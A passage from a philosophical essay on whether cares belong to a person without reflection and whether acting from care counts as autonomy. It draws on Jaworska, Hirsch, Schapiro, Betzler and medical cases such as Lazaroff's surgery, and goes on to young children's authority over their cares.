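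So the theory could in principle be refuted. Sripada describes the four dispositions without referring to whether an attitude is internal, so a person who had all four towards something but was clearly alienated from it would be a counterexample. McConnell's addicted people are a serious attempt at a related counterexample, since they seem to have all four dispositions towards being high, and he thinks Sripada's theory is wrong about their responsibility.

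Claims about what a particular person cares about are harder to test. Sripada allows in a footnote that someone can have a care whose dispositions never show themselves. He compares it to a poison, which is still a poison if the person who swallows it takes an antidote in time. But we can find out what a poison does without the antidote. Anyone who attributes a hidden care to a person should be able to say what is blocking its dispositions and how she would react if nothing blocked them. If the block is removed and she still doesn't react that way, we should conclude that she doesn't have the care. Without such a rule, Sripada could explain away almost any evidence about an individual.

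### A condition on how the care was formed

Someone who still thinks implanted cares are alien could add that a care is a person's own only if it didn't come about in the wrong way. Whether this condition makes reflection necessary again depends on what counts as the wrong way. If it rules out only brainwashing and tampering with the person's brain, she needn't reflect at all, and three-year-old Paul's care for his hamster meets the condition. If it requires that she had an opportunity to examine and shape her cares, as Zhang's condition on responsibility might suggest, then the cares of small children don't meet it, and neither do those of adults who never had the opportunity.

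The less demanding version doesn't help with Marta, whose love had an ordinary beginning. It also excludes cares hardly anyone would want to exclude. Suppose a cult indoctrinates a girl into believing she must look after the younger children, and she comes to love one little boy. At twenty she escapes and takes him with her. She would never have loved him without the indoctrination, but it is hard to believe that her love isn't her own.

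### Christman's test

In *The Politics of Persons*, the philosopher John Christman asks whether a person would be alienated from one of her traits if she reflected on it. Alienation, he writes, "involves feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it". The test is whether she would feel and judge this way across a variety of situations, in light of her life story and with nothing distorting her reflection. She can pass it without approving of the trait or even being able to give it up. Christman offers the test as part of an account of autonomy, but we could also use it as a condition on whether a care is a person's own.

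The test is much easier to pass than Frankfurt's. Rosa's concern for her brother passes even though she has never thought about it, because we have no reason to think she would want to repudiate it if she did. Christman himself objects, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, that some accounts of autonomy may require more reflection and self-understanding than most of us ever achieve. Marta's love for her husband would probably fail if her disgust lasted.

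Even so, the test brings back reflection in hypothetical form. This is harmless for Rosa, since we can imagine her thinking about her brother. To apply the test to Paul, we would have to imagine a boy who had an autobiography and could judge whether his worry about Fluffy belonged in it. It is hard to see why that imaginary boy's opinion should determine whether the real Paul's worry is his own. We could say instead that a child who can't reflect can't be alienated, and so passes automatically. But then something other than the test makes his care his own, and we still have to explain what it is. Similar problems arise for some people with dementia.

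The test may also miss cases among adults. *Alienation, Freedom, and Dignity* distinguishes subjective alienation, which depends on a person's own attitudes, from objective alienation, which she may have without feeling it. Its example of objective alienation is someone at odds with herself because she fails to develop her talents. A woman whose upbringing was thoroughly oppressive might reflect for a year and not feel constrained by anything. Christman can reply that oppression has distorted her reflection, but he then needs a way to recognize the distortion without assuming which of her cares are alien.

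Addiction raises the opposite problem. In *The Importance of Self-Narration in Recovery from Addiction*, McConnell and Snoek (2018) draw on interviews with addicted people to argue that people come to identify with the parts of their life story that others keep confirming. Once that story is about addiction, recovery can feel alien. A person may go on living out a story she dislikes because it represents who she takes herself to be. If feeling alienated from a care were enough to make it alien, it would be her hope of recovering that wasn't hers. Christman can avoid this conclusion, since the addicted person probably doesn't want to repudiate her hope. Still, a care can feel foreign just because it is new, or because nobody else believes in it yet.

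### Cares that reflection can disown

On a mixed view, a person's cares are her own by default, but she can disown them by reflecting. Paul's concern for Fluffy is his because he cares, and he can't disown it. Rosa could disown her concern for her brother but hasn't. Marta has disowned her love, so it is no longer hers. Reflection therefore matters only for people who are capable of it, and even they don't have to endorse their cares for those cares to be their own.

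The view makes disowning a care too easy, since a person can't do it just by saying so, as Leonard would find with his grudge. It also has a strange consequence for people who don't reflect. Suppose another woman loves her violent former husband exactly as Marta loves hers, and lies awake over the same kind of news, but has never asked herself what she thinks of this love. On this view, her love would be her own but Marta's wouldn't.

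We would also need to know what makes Marta's repudiation her own. If it is her own because it comes from her concern for her safety and self-respect, then her love conflicts with other things she cares about, as Amira's attachments conflict with each other. That conflict alone doesn't make her love alien to her.

It would be better to say that reflection can change how much authority a care has. Marta can adopt what Bratman calls a self-governing policy, in this case to give her love no weight if her husband writes and asks to meet. If she sticks to it, her love no longer influences what she does, though it is still hers, and she will probably still be upset if he is ill. Someone recovering from addiction can treat his love of heroin in the same way without denying that he loves it. This version requires reflection only from people who want to take authority away from one of their cares.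 Paul can't do that, so his parents will have to restrain his concern for Fluffy if that is ever necessary.

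## Does acting from care count as autonomy?

Suppose a man calls Joan and says he will hurt Sam unless she leaves her car behind the supermarket with the keys in it. She does so within ten minutes. Giving up the car expresses her caring about Sam as clearly as almost anything she has done, and the care is certainly hers. But she isn't governing herself when she does it. The man has taken control of what she does, and he could do so only because she cares about Sam.

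A choice can come from a person's own care without being autonomous. Most theories of autonomy have further requirements, and Hirsch describes four conditions that many of them share. Her example is Helen, who has had several exhausting rounds of chemotherapy for breast cancer. Helen refuses another round, although her doctor warns her that this makes a cure much less likely. She understands her situation and what each option would lead to. Neither another person nor something like an obsessive-compulsive disorder controls her decision. She is able to make the decision and tell her doctors about it. She also decides for reasons of her own, and this last condition involves identification.

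Joan has reasons of her own for giving up the car, but the man's threat controls her. She would fall short of autonomy in a different way if a doctor got her to enter Sam in a drug trial by hiding that ordinary antibiotics were already working. She would sign the form because she cared about Sam, without understanding what she was choosing. A man who has had a severe stroke may understand his situation and know what matters to him, but be unable to tell anyone.

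These conditions apply to particular choices. Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, notes that in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the standard work in the field, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress also examine what makes a choice or action autonomous and don't offer general criteria for an autonomous person. Joan is an autonomous person by any ordinary standard, and one phone call doesn't change that. Conversely, Jaworska points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* that someone who can no longer make very complex medical decisions may still decide perfectly well about everyday matters.

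### Lazaroff's surgery

Jaworska's main discussion of autonomy and caring starts from a real patient, whom the surgeon Atul Gawande calls Joseph Lazaroff in *A Surgeon's Notes on an Imperfect Science*. Lazaroff was a city administrator in his early sixties with an untreatable cancer that had spread through his body, and he had at most a few months to live. A tumour was pressing on his spinal cord, and he was losing the use of his legs. He could go home with hospice care, which gave him the best chance of dying peacefully in his own bed, or have a spinal operation that wouldn't cure him but might preserve or restore some strength in his legs. The surgeons would have to collapse a lung to reach the spine, and he was unlikely to survive the operation and get home.

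Lazaroff wanted the operation. His wife had died after a long time on a ventilator, and his son David told Gawande that since then his father had often said he didn't want anything like that to happen to him. David had recently asked him whether heroic measures still made sense. "Don't you give up on me," Lazaroff told him, and signed the consent form. The surgeons removed the tumour, but his lungs didn't recover. He spent two weeks sedated on a ventilator, sometimes waking and thrashing, until David asked the doctors to stop.

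Gawande thinks Lazaroff chose badly, and would have thought so even if the operation had gone well. In his view, the choice went against Lazaroff's deepest interests as Lazaroff himself saw them. He wonders whether it was a mistake even to tell Lazaroff that surgery was possible, and says that doctors sometimes have to steer patients towards what is right for them.

This is a tempting kind of paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Gawande's father, also a doctor, used to refuse vasectomies to men who were unmarried, childless or "too young", putting his own view of their lives in place of theirs. A doctor who kept Lazaroff from having surgery could say that she, by contrast, was protecting the values he had expressed for years from a choice that contradicted them. If people govern themselves by acting on their values, she wouldn't seem to be overriding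 his autonomy.

### Minimal autonomy

In *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism* (2008), Jaworska argues that this line of thought is dangerous, because a person can choose against his own values and still be exercising autonomy. She thinks caring is integral to some expressions of autonomy. If a choice that contradicts someone's values comes from something he cares about, he may be governing himself in making it, which she calls minimal autonomy. Her argument relies on her view that cares don't need reflection or evaluation to be a person's own. If that is right, a doctor who blocks a choice that comes from a care is overriding the patient himself, even if she does so in the name of his values.

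Jaworska concludes only that such a choice may still command the highest level of protection against paternalism, and that doctors should therefore be especially careful before deciding that a choice has nothing to do with the patient's autonomy. She doesn't have to prove that Lazaroff's choice was autonomous, only that its conflict with his values doesn't show that it wasn't.

The reviewer of *Naturalized Bioethics* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds this liberating, and takes Jaworska to mean that we needn't be true to ourselves to act autonomously. That seems backwards. If Lazaroff's choice was autonomous because he cared about staying alive, then it was true to a part of him that he had left out of his statements about ventilators. Someone whose choice had nothing to do with what he cared about would have no claim to minimal autonomy.

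Lazaroff was presumably acting from care for his own life, and some evidence suggests this was more than panic. When his doctors told him he might have only weeks to live, he kept talking about the day he would go back to work. Gawande says it was clear above all that Lazaroff wanted to live, so Gawande and Jaworska could agree about what moved him.

But Gawande also thinks Lazaroff didn't understand what the surgeons were offering, and Jaworska's argument doesn't answer that complaint. The neurosurgeon had warned Lazaroff at length that he might have a stroke, get stuck on a ventilator or die. Yet when Gawande brought the consent form, Lazaroff said that nobody had told him he could die from the operation. He seemed to believe that by holding off paralysis he could hold off death. If so, his choice came from a care but rested on a mistake, rather like Joan's signature on the drug trial form,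 and showing that the care was his own wouldn't correct the mistake.

It also affects what counts as paternalism. If Lazaroff had misunderstood, a doctor who sat down with him again and explained that surgery wouldn't give him more time would be helping him decide for himself. Never mentioning surgery would be much more like Gawande's father's practice, because it would leave Lazaroff no decision to make.

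Jaworska's argument works better for a slightly different patient. Suppose he can explain in his own words that he will die within months whatever happens, that he may well die on a ventilator as his wife did, and that at best he will be able to stand for a few weeks. He agrees that he always said he would refuse this sort of thing. He still wants the operation, because he can't bear to lie there and let his legs go. His dread of the ventilator is probably a care as well, so he has to choose between two things that matter to him, and it is hard to see what would entitle a doctor to overrule his choice.

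One might object that minimal autonomy is too easy to achieve. The dieter from earlier gives in to temptation when she eats the cake, and perhaps she cares about her self-indulgence too. It would be odd to call her a model of self-government, but she doesn't need to be one to be protected from interference. Nobody thinks her friends may take the plate away because she is acting against her values. We normally let adults make choices that are much less than ideally autonomous, provided they understand what they are doing and nobody is controlling them. This helps Jaworska, but it also limits what caring contributes, since the dieter's friends should leave the cake alone even if she is eating it on a whim. In a case like Lazaroff's, caring defeats one excuse for interfering, namely that the choice isn't really the patient's.

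### Being able to value and being able to act on it

Jaworska had already separated two parts of autonomy in earlier work on dementia. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defined the capacity for autonomy as the ability to act from preferences, convictions or a character that are genuinely one's own. He thought that people with serious dementia lose this capacity, a premise Jaworska disputes in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she points out that his definition combines the ability to value, which means having genuine convictions or a sense of self, with the ability to enact one's values in the complicated circumstances of real life.

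Brain disorders often damage a person's ability to figure out how to act on her values but leave her ability to hold them. A patient may be convinced that helping others is good, but have such a poor memory that she can't work out how to do it. On Dworkin's view, she can't run her life by her own values and so isn't autonomous. For Jaworska, it matters most whether she still has the values that autonomous decisions start from. If she does, the interests that come from those values have the authority to determine how others treat her. She doesn't need to be able to act on her values without help, because part of the job of a surrogate, the person who makes decisions on her behalf, is to help her do so.

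This is plausible partly because everyone depends on other people to carry out their decisions. A woman who wants to leave her house to her niece but can't draft a valid will hires a solicitor, and the will is still hers. Valuing comes first in the sense that the solicitor would have nothing to write down without her wishes.

However, the woman can read the draft and complain that the solicitor has left the house to the wrong niece. A patient who can't follow what her surrogate is doing can't check it in this way. Her life may follow her values if the surrogate is honest and perceptive, but it seems a stretch to say that she directs it. Jaworska's argument supports the claim that other people should be guided by what such a patient values, but it is less convincing as an argument that she governs herself.

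Jaworska's discussion of people who have never been able to make complicated medical decisions supports the same conclusion. Such a patient may care deeply about painting or dancing, and one treatment may let her continue while another doesn't. Jaworska thinks a surrogate should try to decide from the patient's point of view, but without treating the patient's values as entirely decisive, since the patient may be unable to see that something she values would wreck everything else she values. She adds that this isn't respect for autonomy, at least as people usually understand autonomous choice, because the patient has never been autonomous. But if the starting points of decisions matter most for autonomy, it isn't obvious why a patient must have been competent in the past.

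There is also a gap between this argument and the earlier one about Lazaroff, which concerns valuing. Minimal autonomy rests on caring, which on Jaworska's view doesn't require any judgment that something is good. It is fairly easy to see why others should defer to a person's conviction that she ought to help people, since it already contains an opinion about how to live. A care need not contain an opinion, so to give cares the same authority, Jaworska has to rely on her claim that they hold a person's mind together and are therefore the person's own.

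### Lower and higher bars

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, also responding to Dworkin, proposes a simpler requirement. As Jaworska explains Shiffrin's view, a key point of autonomy is exercising one's own will, which means controlling one's experiences by making choices and carrying them out. Someone who wants to wear the blue jumper and puts it on does this, even if nothing she values or cares about is at stake. Shiffrin thinks we should protect this ability for as long as a person has it.

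Beauchamp and Childress require more for autonomy. According to Hirsch, they count a choice as autonomous if the person makes it intentionally, understands what she is choosing and is free of controlling influences. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and Beauchamp and Childress think the context determines how much is enough. They say obligations to respect autonomy don't extend to people who can't act autonomously enough and can't be helped to do so, such as young children and some people with drug addictions.

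| Account | What it requires | What protection follows |
|---|---|---|
| Shiffrin | Having preferences, making choices and acting on them | Others should protect the exercise of her will, and her present interests can override earlier ones |
| Jaworska on valuing | Having genuine values, even if she can't act on them unaided | Interests based on her values have authority, and others should help her to act on them |
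| Jaworska on minimal autonomy | Making a choice that comes from caring, even against her own values | The choice may deserve the highest protection against paternalism |
| Beauchamp and Childress | Choosing intentionally, with enough understanding and without controlling influences | She has the right to consent to treatment or refuse it |

The accounts can't be neatly ranked by how demanding they are. Shiffrin's is the least demanding in most respects, but it requires that a person be able to carry out a choice, which Jaworska's account of valuing doesn't. Beauchamp and Childress require a good deal of understanding, but their three conditions, as Hirsch reports them, don't require that a choice come from anything the person values or cares about.

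Another of Gawande's patients shows how this can matter. Mrs. McLaughlin, a woman in her fifties, refused to get out of bed two days after a major abdominal operation. Gawande explained that staying there put her at risk of pneumonia and blood clots. She said she understood, but she was tired and he should leave her be. She exercised her will, and as far as we can tell she met Beauchamp and Childress's conditions. But nothing suggests that she cared about staying in bed, in the sense that Lazaroff cared about living. The chief resident then sat on her bed, chatted a little, took her hand and told her it was time to get up. She got up and said it hadn't been so bad.

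The chief resident would have wronged Mrs. McLaughlin by dragging her out of bed, and Shiffrin can explain why, as can Beauchamp and Childress. So a choice doesn't have to express a care to deserve protection. But talking Mrs. McLaughlin out of her refusal seems less serious than talking someone out of a choice that his whole life has led up to. Jaworska makes a similar point on behalf of someone who wants a higher bar than Shiffrin's. Such a person can accept that controlling one's experiences matters, but think that expressing one's values matters in a quite different way, so a person's values should take priority when they conflict with her later preferences. This seems right when the preference is slight and a lot is at stake. When someone only wants the blue jumper, her preference usually doesn't conflict with her values, so she should have it.

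### A duty to help without a right to consent

Hirsch (2023) accepts that people who can't understand a medical decision have no right to give or refuse informed consent to it. Her main example is Martha, a 75-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. Martha loves taking part in research on the disease, is very satisfied afterwards, and becomes aggressive when the staff won't let her join in. Hirsch thinks giving Martha the right to informed consent would be pointless, because Martha can't adequately understand or assess the information. Granting it wouldn't show any appreciation of the autonomy she still has.

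In Hirsch's view, others owe Martha help in exercising that autonomy. They should make it easier for her to take part in the decision by giving her more time, using pictures, and having someone she trusts talk to her. The University Hospital in Geneva already runs a programme for patients with disabilities that uses comics to explain basic medical terms and procedures. Others should also help Martha act on what she cares about. She can't register for a study or turn up at the right place at the right time, so someone else may have to arrange almost all of it. These duties can be much more demanding than the duty to inform Helen, who only needs the facts and perhaps someone to talk them over with.

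The duties aren't absolute. Martha is very ill on some days, and Hirsch says carers must weigh Martha's wish to take part against her health. Hirsch also takes seriously Marina Oshana's worry that valuing autonomy too much could lead us to push people into directing their own lives when they can't manage it.

Hirsch argues for these duties on the grounds that autonomy is valuable for its own sake. She borrows a thought experiment from Steven Wall, in which an adviser knows all your talents and desires and always wants the best for you. Wall thinks most people would refuse to let the adviser run their lives, which suggests that they value leading their own lives apart from any benefit it brings. Hirsch then argues that if autonomy is valuable for its own sake, it is already valuable in its beginnings and in its less complete forms.

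The last step of Hirsch's argument doesn't follow in general, since a finished cathedral can be valuable for its own sake even if its first few stones aren't. The thought experiment may even count against her. People refuse the adviser because they want to run their own lives, but Martha can't run hers, and whoever arranges her research visits will look rather like the adviser. Hirsch is more convincing when she relies on what caring already is. Martha's caring expresses what is important to her now, whether or not it might lead to something valuable later, so it meets one of the four conditions that Helen meets.

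Hirsch's terminology reflects this difficulty. An earlier version of her paper called cares a "pre-form" of autonomy, and the published abstract still does. But in a footnote, she says the term is no longer appropriate if people can exercise autonomy through their emotions, and that cares are better described as a manifestation of autonomy.

### Are these just interests?

A sceptic can grant that Martha's caring matters and still ask why we should call it autonomy. We could say instead that she has interests, some of which last longer and matter more to her than others. Those interests would give her carers a reason to take her to the research centre, and we wouldn't have to claim that she governs herself.

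One of Hirsch's four replies is that the term "interests" doesn't capture how cares form a person's identity. This distinguishes cares from passing wants, but the sceptic can draw the same distinction by saying that some interests are central to who a person is. As Hirsch notes, Kalle Grill thinks a choice or desire matters according to how important it is to the person, regardless of how competent or voluntary it is. Grill can therefore give great weight to Martha's wish without deciding whether she is autonomous.

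Jaworska also says that talk of interests would invite confusion with interests in well-being that everyone has, such as avoiding pain. The warning is sensible because carers who consider a patient's best interests may well think first of comfort and safety. But it is only a reason to use the word "interests" more carefully. She also says that a judgment about someone's best interests can be as individual as the best theory of well-being makes it.

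Her other two replies are that calling cares a manifestation of autonomy makes it explicit that they deserve respect apart from the person's well-being, and that it shows why we shouldn't override them paternalistically without good reason. The sceptic will say that both replies assume that cares are a form of autonomy. If they are, they deserve the respect that autonomy deserves, but the usefulness of calling them autonomy doesn't show that they are.

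Even so, Hirsch seems right that well-being leaves something out. Martha says that she wants to help herself *and others*. Suppose the visits tire her, and she would be slightly more content overall staying at the day centre and listening to music. Her carers would still have some reason to take her, because helping with the research matters to her for reasons other than her own contentment. The sceptic could answer that getting what she cares about is part of her well-being, but that would be a strange way to explain why she should go, since she isn't going for the sake of her well-being.

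This gives us a reason to respect Martha's caring that is at least similar to the reason for respecting Helen's refusal. Whether to call it a reason of autonomy is partly a question about words. Calling it that does no harm as long as nobody infers that Martha can make the decision alone. Hirsch doesn't infer this, since she denies that Martha has the right to informed consent.

### Full moral standing

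In "Caring and Full Moral Standing" (2007), Jaworska makes a different claim, that the capacity to care is sufficient for full moral standing. Full moral standing is roughly the strongest entitlement to other people's moral consideration, the kind we normally think persons have. Her claim leaves open whether someone who can't care might have it for another reason.

This claim is different from one about autonomy, but the two are easy to confuse, particularly because Jaworska also says that someone who can still value things remains "a being of a morally privileged type" whose values have authority over how others treat her. Someone can have the privileged moral status without the authority. A three-year-old, for example, may matter as much as any adult even though her parents decide whether she is vaccinated.

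A person also has moral standing at all times. Joan has full standing under a general anaesthetic, when she isn't choosing anything, and when the man on the phone makes her give up her car. Her standing helps explain why he wrongs her by threatening her, and why the doctor wronged her by hiding the truth about the antibiotics. But it doesn't make her decision to hand over the car, or her signature on the consent form, any more autonomous.

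## Do young children's cares have authority?

Maya is five and her brother Ben is two. Their family's old dog, Bruno, has a tumour that the vet can't treat. He has stopped eating and whines whenever he gets up, so the vet is coming to the house on Friday to put him down. Maya overheard her parents arranging it. Since then she has refused to leave his basket, eaten her supper beside him on the kitchen floor, and said that nobody is allowed to take him away. Ben has covered the dog with his own blanket.

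If Jaworska is right, Maya's concern for Bruno can be entirely her own, like Paul's concern for his hamster. A child's care has authority, as the term is used here, if other people have a reason to follow it because it is hers, and not only because following it would be good for her. But Maya's parents decide when she goes to bed and whether she sees a dentist, and few people think they wrong her by doing so. Her care could therefore be her own without having authority.

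### Do two-year-olds care?

The philosopher Monika Betzler thinks young children's cares have authority. In *Enhancing the Capacity for Autonomy* (2015), she says developmental psychologists have shown that children as young as two can care. In her examples, they try to comfort their mothers, or try repeatedly to tie their shoelaces. They are delighted when they succeed, and throw tantrums if someone stops them. Betzler doesn't cite particular studies for this, so we have to judge the claim by the behaviour she describes.

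The child's attempts to tie his shoelaces are weak evidence of caring. He persists, and his feelings depend on how the attempts go. But on Betzler's explanation, he enjoys making something happen himself, so he might be just as happy with a zip. He doesn't seem to care about the shoelace itself, and nothing can go well or badly for a shoelace anyway.

Comforting a parent is closer to caring, because the child is responding to how someone else is doing, though he might only want the crying to stop. One way to find out would be to take him somewhere he couldn't hear it. If he settled down at once, the noise was probably upsetting him, but if he kept asking about his mother or tried to go back to her with a toy, he was probably concerned about her. Even then, his concern might last only five minutes. An experimenter who watches a toddler for one afternoon can find sympathy, but a care is a lasting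 pattern, so she would have to follow the same child for weeks to see whether his worry, pleasure and efforts kept returning to the same person. Parents see much more of this than experimenters do, though they are not neutral observers.

Betzler also says that children are more or less driven by their most urgent desires and waver a lot about what they find important. This seems to conflict with her claim that two-year-olds care, since she thinks caring is stable. But both claims could be true. Ben might look for Bruno every morning for a year and still abandon him whenever someone opened a packet of biscuits. Adults also sometimes act on urges against their lasting cares, and toddlers are much worse at resisting urges.

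The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further than Betzler. Gheaus quotes her in *The 'Intrinsic Goods of Childhood' and the Just Society* as saying that young children are in some ways "more caring" than adults. Gopnik's remark summarizes a whole field and doesn't separate moments of sympathy from lasting cares. Still, there is a good historical reason not to be too confident about what small children lack. Gheaus recalls that in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries people believed newborns couldn't feel pain, and doctors operated on them without anaesthetic.

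### Maya and Ben by three standards

Shoemaker's original account, on which caring is emotional vulnerability, is the easiest for a small child to satisfy. Maya is frightened when Bruno won't eat and relieved when he drinks some water. Ben cries when Bruno whines and laughs when he wags his tail. Ben also fetched a blanket when he could have gone into another room to get away from the dog's distress, which suggests that he wasn't merely catching it.

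Ben's feelings depend only on what he can see and hear. If painkillers let Bruno sleep comfortably, Ben will be cheerful, while Maya will remember that Bruno is still dying. This limits what Ben can feel about Bruno, but it doesn't show that he doesn't care. Joan would have been cheerful too if a faulty monitor had told her that Sam was getting better.

For Jaworska, a care must also connect a person's emotions, desires and plans. Maya has saved some sausage in case Bruno gets hungry in the night, and she has told her teacher that she can't come to school on Friday. Ben plans little beyond the blanket. Betzler says that children don't sufficiently understand themselves as agents who persist over time, and this must be truer of Ben than of Maya. But Jaworska requires only that these connections exist, not that the child understand them. When Ben wakes up and looks for Bruno, his search depends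 on what he felt about Bruno yesterday, even if he doesn't think of himself as someone who existed yesterday. He seems to meet this requirement as well, though his care unifies much less of his life than Maya's does.

Sripada's account is harder for Ben to satisfy. Sripada thinks a care is made up of four dispositions. Ben plausibly has two of them, since he seems to want Bruno to be comfortable for its own sake and his emotions depend on how Bruno is doing. The other two are wanting to go on caring and judging the object of the care favourably.

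Maya shows signs of both. When her grandfather tells her kindly that she will have forgotten Bruno by Christmas, she shouts that she won't. She is upset at the thought of no longer caring about him, which is different from being upset at losing him. She also tells her father to turn the radio down because Bruno is ill, so she treats the dog's illness as a reason.

Nothing Ben does suggests that he has any attitude towards his own caring. He wants Bruno, but there is no sign that he wants to keep wanting him. He does say "good dog", but he may only be repeating what people say to dogs. Sripada could reply that these attitudes are dispositions, which can exist without showing themselves. But then something about Ben *now* would have to lead him to judge Bruno's comfort worthwhile if the occasion arose, and he doesn't yet have the concepts to make that judgment. If acquiring them later were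 enough, he would already be disposed to do algebra.

So Sripada may have to say that Ben has no cares, and therefore no deep self. This does little harm to his theory of responsibility, since hardly anyone wants to hold a two-year-old responsible for anything, but it is much less attractive as an account of ownership. Over the next few years Ben will gradually learn to give reasons and to think about his own feelings, and it would be strange if his devotion to the dog became his own only partway through. It seems better to say that two of the dispositions can be enough for a care, and that the other two are normal in older carers. That would bring Sripada's account of what belongs to a person closer to Jaworska's.

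### Choosing badly and not choosing for oneself

Someone could accept that both children care about Bruno and still think that neither has any say in what happens to him. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro gives one of the main defences of adults' authority over children in *What is a child?* (1999). She begins with the thought that it is wrong to treat someone like a child unless she is one, because that means acting as if her life were not quite hers to lead and her choices not quite hers to make. Schapiro then asks what about children could justify treating them this way.

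In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Schapiro describes how adults override children's choices in ways they wouldn't override another adult's. An injured adult may refuse treatment that would save his life, and an adult who can't read may turn down lessons, but children have to go to school and have baths whether they like it or not. Even a considerate father who asks his two-year-old which pyjamas she wants will usually step in if she insists on thin ones on a freezing night. If he did the same to his wife, she could fairly complain that he was treating her like a child. Schapiro says that a child's opinion has "consultative" but not "authoritative" force, so an adult should consider it but makes the final decision.

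One common justification for paternalism towards children is that they make bad choices. Schapiro calls this the proficiency argument and thinks it won't satisfy anyone who strongly opposes paternalism towards adults. Howard Cohen, a defender of children's liberation, points out that plenty of adults can't manage complicated legal or financial decisions either. They hire advisers, and they are free to ignore the advice. If bad judgment is the only problem, children should get advisers too.

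Schapiro prefers what she calls the attributability argument. It holds that children can't yet make choices that are their own, whether good or bad.

This seems to conflict with the idea that Maya's care is her own. She refuses to let Bruno go because she cares about him, so it is hard to see whose refusal it is if not hers. Schapiro's answer depends on her view of what an adult is. According to PLATO's *what is a child*, a commentary on the 1999 article, an adult has made herself into a unified reflective agent, who can speak in her own voice and has authority over herself. Children are still working towards this, partly by trying on different selves in play. Schapiro compares their condition to the state of nature in political philosophy, where people live without a government.

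The comparison suggests a way to reconcile Schapiro with Jaworska. People without a government still have interests of their own, but nobody has the authority to settle their disputes. Similarly, Maya can have cares of her own without an established way of deciding between them. Suppose her best friend's birthday party is also on Friday. At breakfast she says she is staying with Bruno. When her friend rings, she puts on her party shoes, but at the front door she bursts into tears and runs back to the basket. Both wishes come from things she cares about, but neither is clearly what Maya herself has decided to do.

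This plausibly describes many five-year-olds on many days. But Amira, who was torn between her fiancé and her parents, may not have had a settled way of deciding either, and that didn't entitle anyone to decide for her. Maya also doesn't waver in the original case. She has been on the kitchen floor since she heard the news, and her will on this subject is more settled than most adults' wills are on most subjects.

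Schapiro can reply that she is justifying a general practice, not each act of interference. She compares it to a teacher's authority to choose next week's reading even when a student has a better suggestion. However, the student agreed to take the course, and Schapiro admits that children made no such agreement. The practice could also be more selective, giving children more say on matters where they do have a settled view. The PLATO commentary raises the related worry that people don't become unified reflective agents on a timetable that matches our ordinary judgments about who is a child.

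In *On Becoming an Adult*, Franklin-Hall (2013) avoids that worry by denying that only capacities matter. He thinks two people can have the same general psychological attributes and still differ in how others may treat them, because one of them is at the beginning of life. If so, Maya couldn't acquire an adult's authority just by caring in a mature way. This makes good sense for decisions that shape a whole life. The decades ahead of Maya are an excellent reason not to let her give up school at five, but they seem a weak reason to ignore her wishes about her dog's last days.

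### The adult she will become

In his essay on the child's right to an open future, Joel Feinberg gives another reason to override children. He thinks adults are usually justified in overriding what a child wants now if this protects the autonomy of the adult she will become. Schooling is an example, since a child who never learns to read loses many options before she is old enough to choose among them.

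Feinberg's argument applies much less to Bruno's case. Maya will have roughly the same options at thirty whether he dies on Friday or the following Tuesday, and whether or not she sits with him. The same is true of much that matters to small children. An appeal to the future adult can justify some restrictions, but we can't use it to decide how to treat a child's cares when her future doesn't depend on them.

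Childhood also has value apart from what comes after it. Gheaus argues that it would be irrational to take a pill that let someone skip childhood, because she would lose a part of her life that was worth having in itself. If Maya were the one dying and would never grow up, Feinberg's argument would give nobody a reason to respect what she cared about. Yet her parents would probably feel they had more reason than usual to let her spend her days with the dog.

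Betzler (2011) thinks parents should promote their children's autonomy. In *Erziehung zur Autonomie als Elternpflicht*, she notes that "an autonomous child" sounds like a contradiction, whereas it is quite natural to say that a child is playing autonomously. The first phrase describes a state that children haven't reached, while the second describes a child using abilities she already has. Betzler thinks parents have obligations regarding those abilities, whatever stage they have reached, and that raising a child *only* to produce an autonomous adult may damage those abilities.

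Betzler thinks an autonomous person needs attitudes that are her own and the ability to guide herself by them over time. Children mostly lack that ability. For attitudes to be a person's own, Betzler requires valuing, which is more demanding than caring. A person who values something believes that it is good, has emotions about it, experiences those emotions as appropriate, and treats considerations about it as reasons. Small children can't do all this, but they can care, and Betzler calls caring a "proto-version" of valuing.

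Parents help a child get from caring to valuing by taking an interest in what she cares about, sympathising when it goes badly, and telling her when she has got something wrong. Betzler thinks they should give the child opportunities to pursue projects rather than simply instil their own values. Projects, in her sense, are complex activities that have their own norms, produce recurring actions and feelings, and come to form part of who someone is. She describes a boy who plays football. He goes to practice every week, is sad when he is too ill to go, and is frustrated when his team loses. Gradually he comes to think of himself as a footballer and can say what is good about the game. His parents may have picked football for him to try, but they mustn't force him to continue if he can't come to value it, nor forbid a project he values unless they have strong reasons.

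One objection is that small children drop most things after a week. Betzler replies that they have "proto-projects", such as a short swimming course, which may or may not develop into full projects. This weakens the notion of a project considerably, but it is a fair description of how children find out what they like.

Looking after Bruno could count as one of Maya's projects, and Betzler's advice about it is sensible. But her main reason for encouraging a child's cares is that they can develop into values. Maya's project is about to end, and her care matters this week even if nothing develops from it. Betzler can accept this more easily than Feinberg can, because she thinks small children can already be autonomous in particular choices, such as what to wear. The father in Schapiro's example would still think he was entitled to veto the thin pyjamas. Betzler and Schapiro may agree about what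 he should do that night but disagree about whether a child who picks a warm pair has exercised her own authority or only some that her father lent her.

Amy Mullin relies less on what children's cares will turn into. She treats children's love for other people as a source of autonomy and stresses stable goals. This suits Maya well, because her stable goals all come from loving Bruno. Mullin also holds that adults may override a child only for the child's own good, and only in matters the child lacks the ability or resources to decide well. They must also respect the abilities the child does have, recognise their own limitations, and avoid holding back the child's developing autonomy.

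Other writers have tried to say how much autonomy children have in general. LaFollette (1998), in *Circumscribed Autonomy*, takes the middle position that children have autonomy within limits. Krepski (2025), in *Why Well-Being as an Educational Aim Constrains Paternalism in Schools*, claims that children's capacities for autonomy are as broad and as important as those of adults. The claim about importance is defensible, but the claim about breadth is hard to believe of a five-year-old, who can love a dog as much as anyone does but can't work out whether another week of treatment would help the dog. What Maya's parents owe her probably depends more on the particular decision than on how much autonomy children have in general.

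### What Maya's parents owe her

Saying that Maya's care "counts" could mean that her parents must hear it, that they must give it weight, or that it settles what happens.

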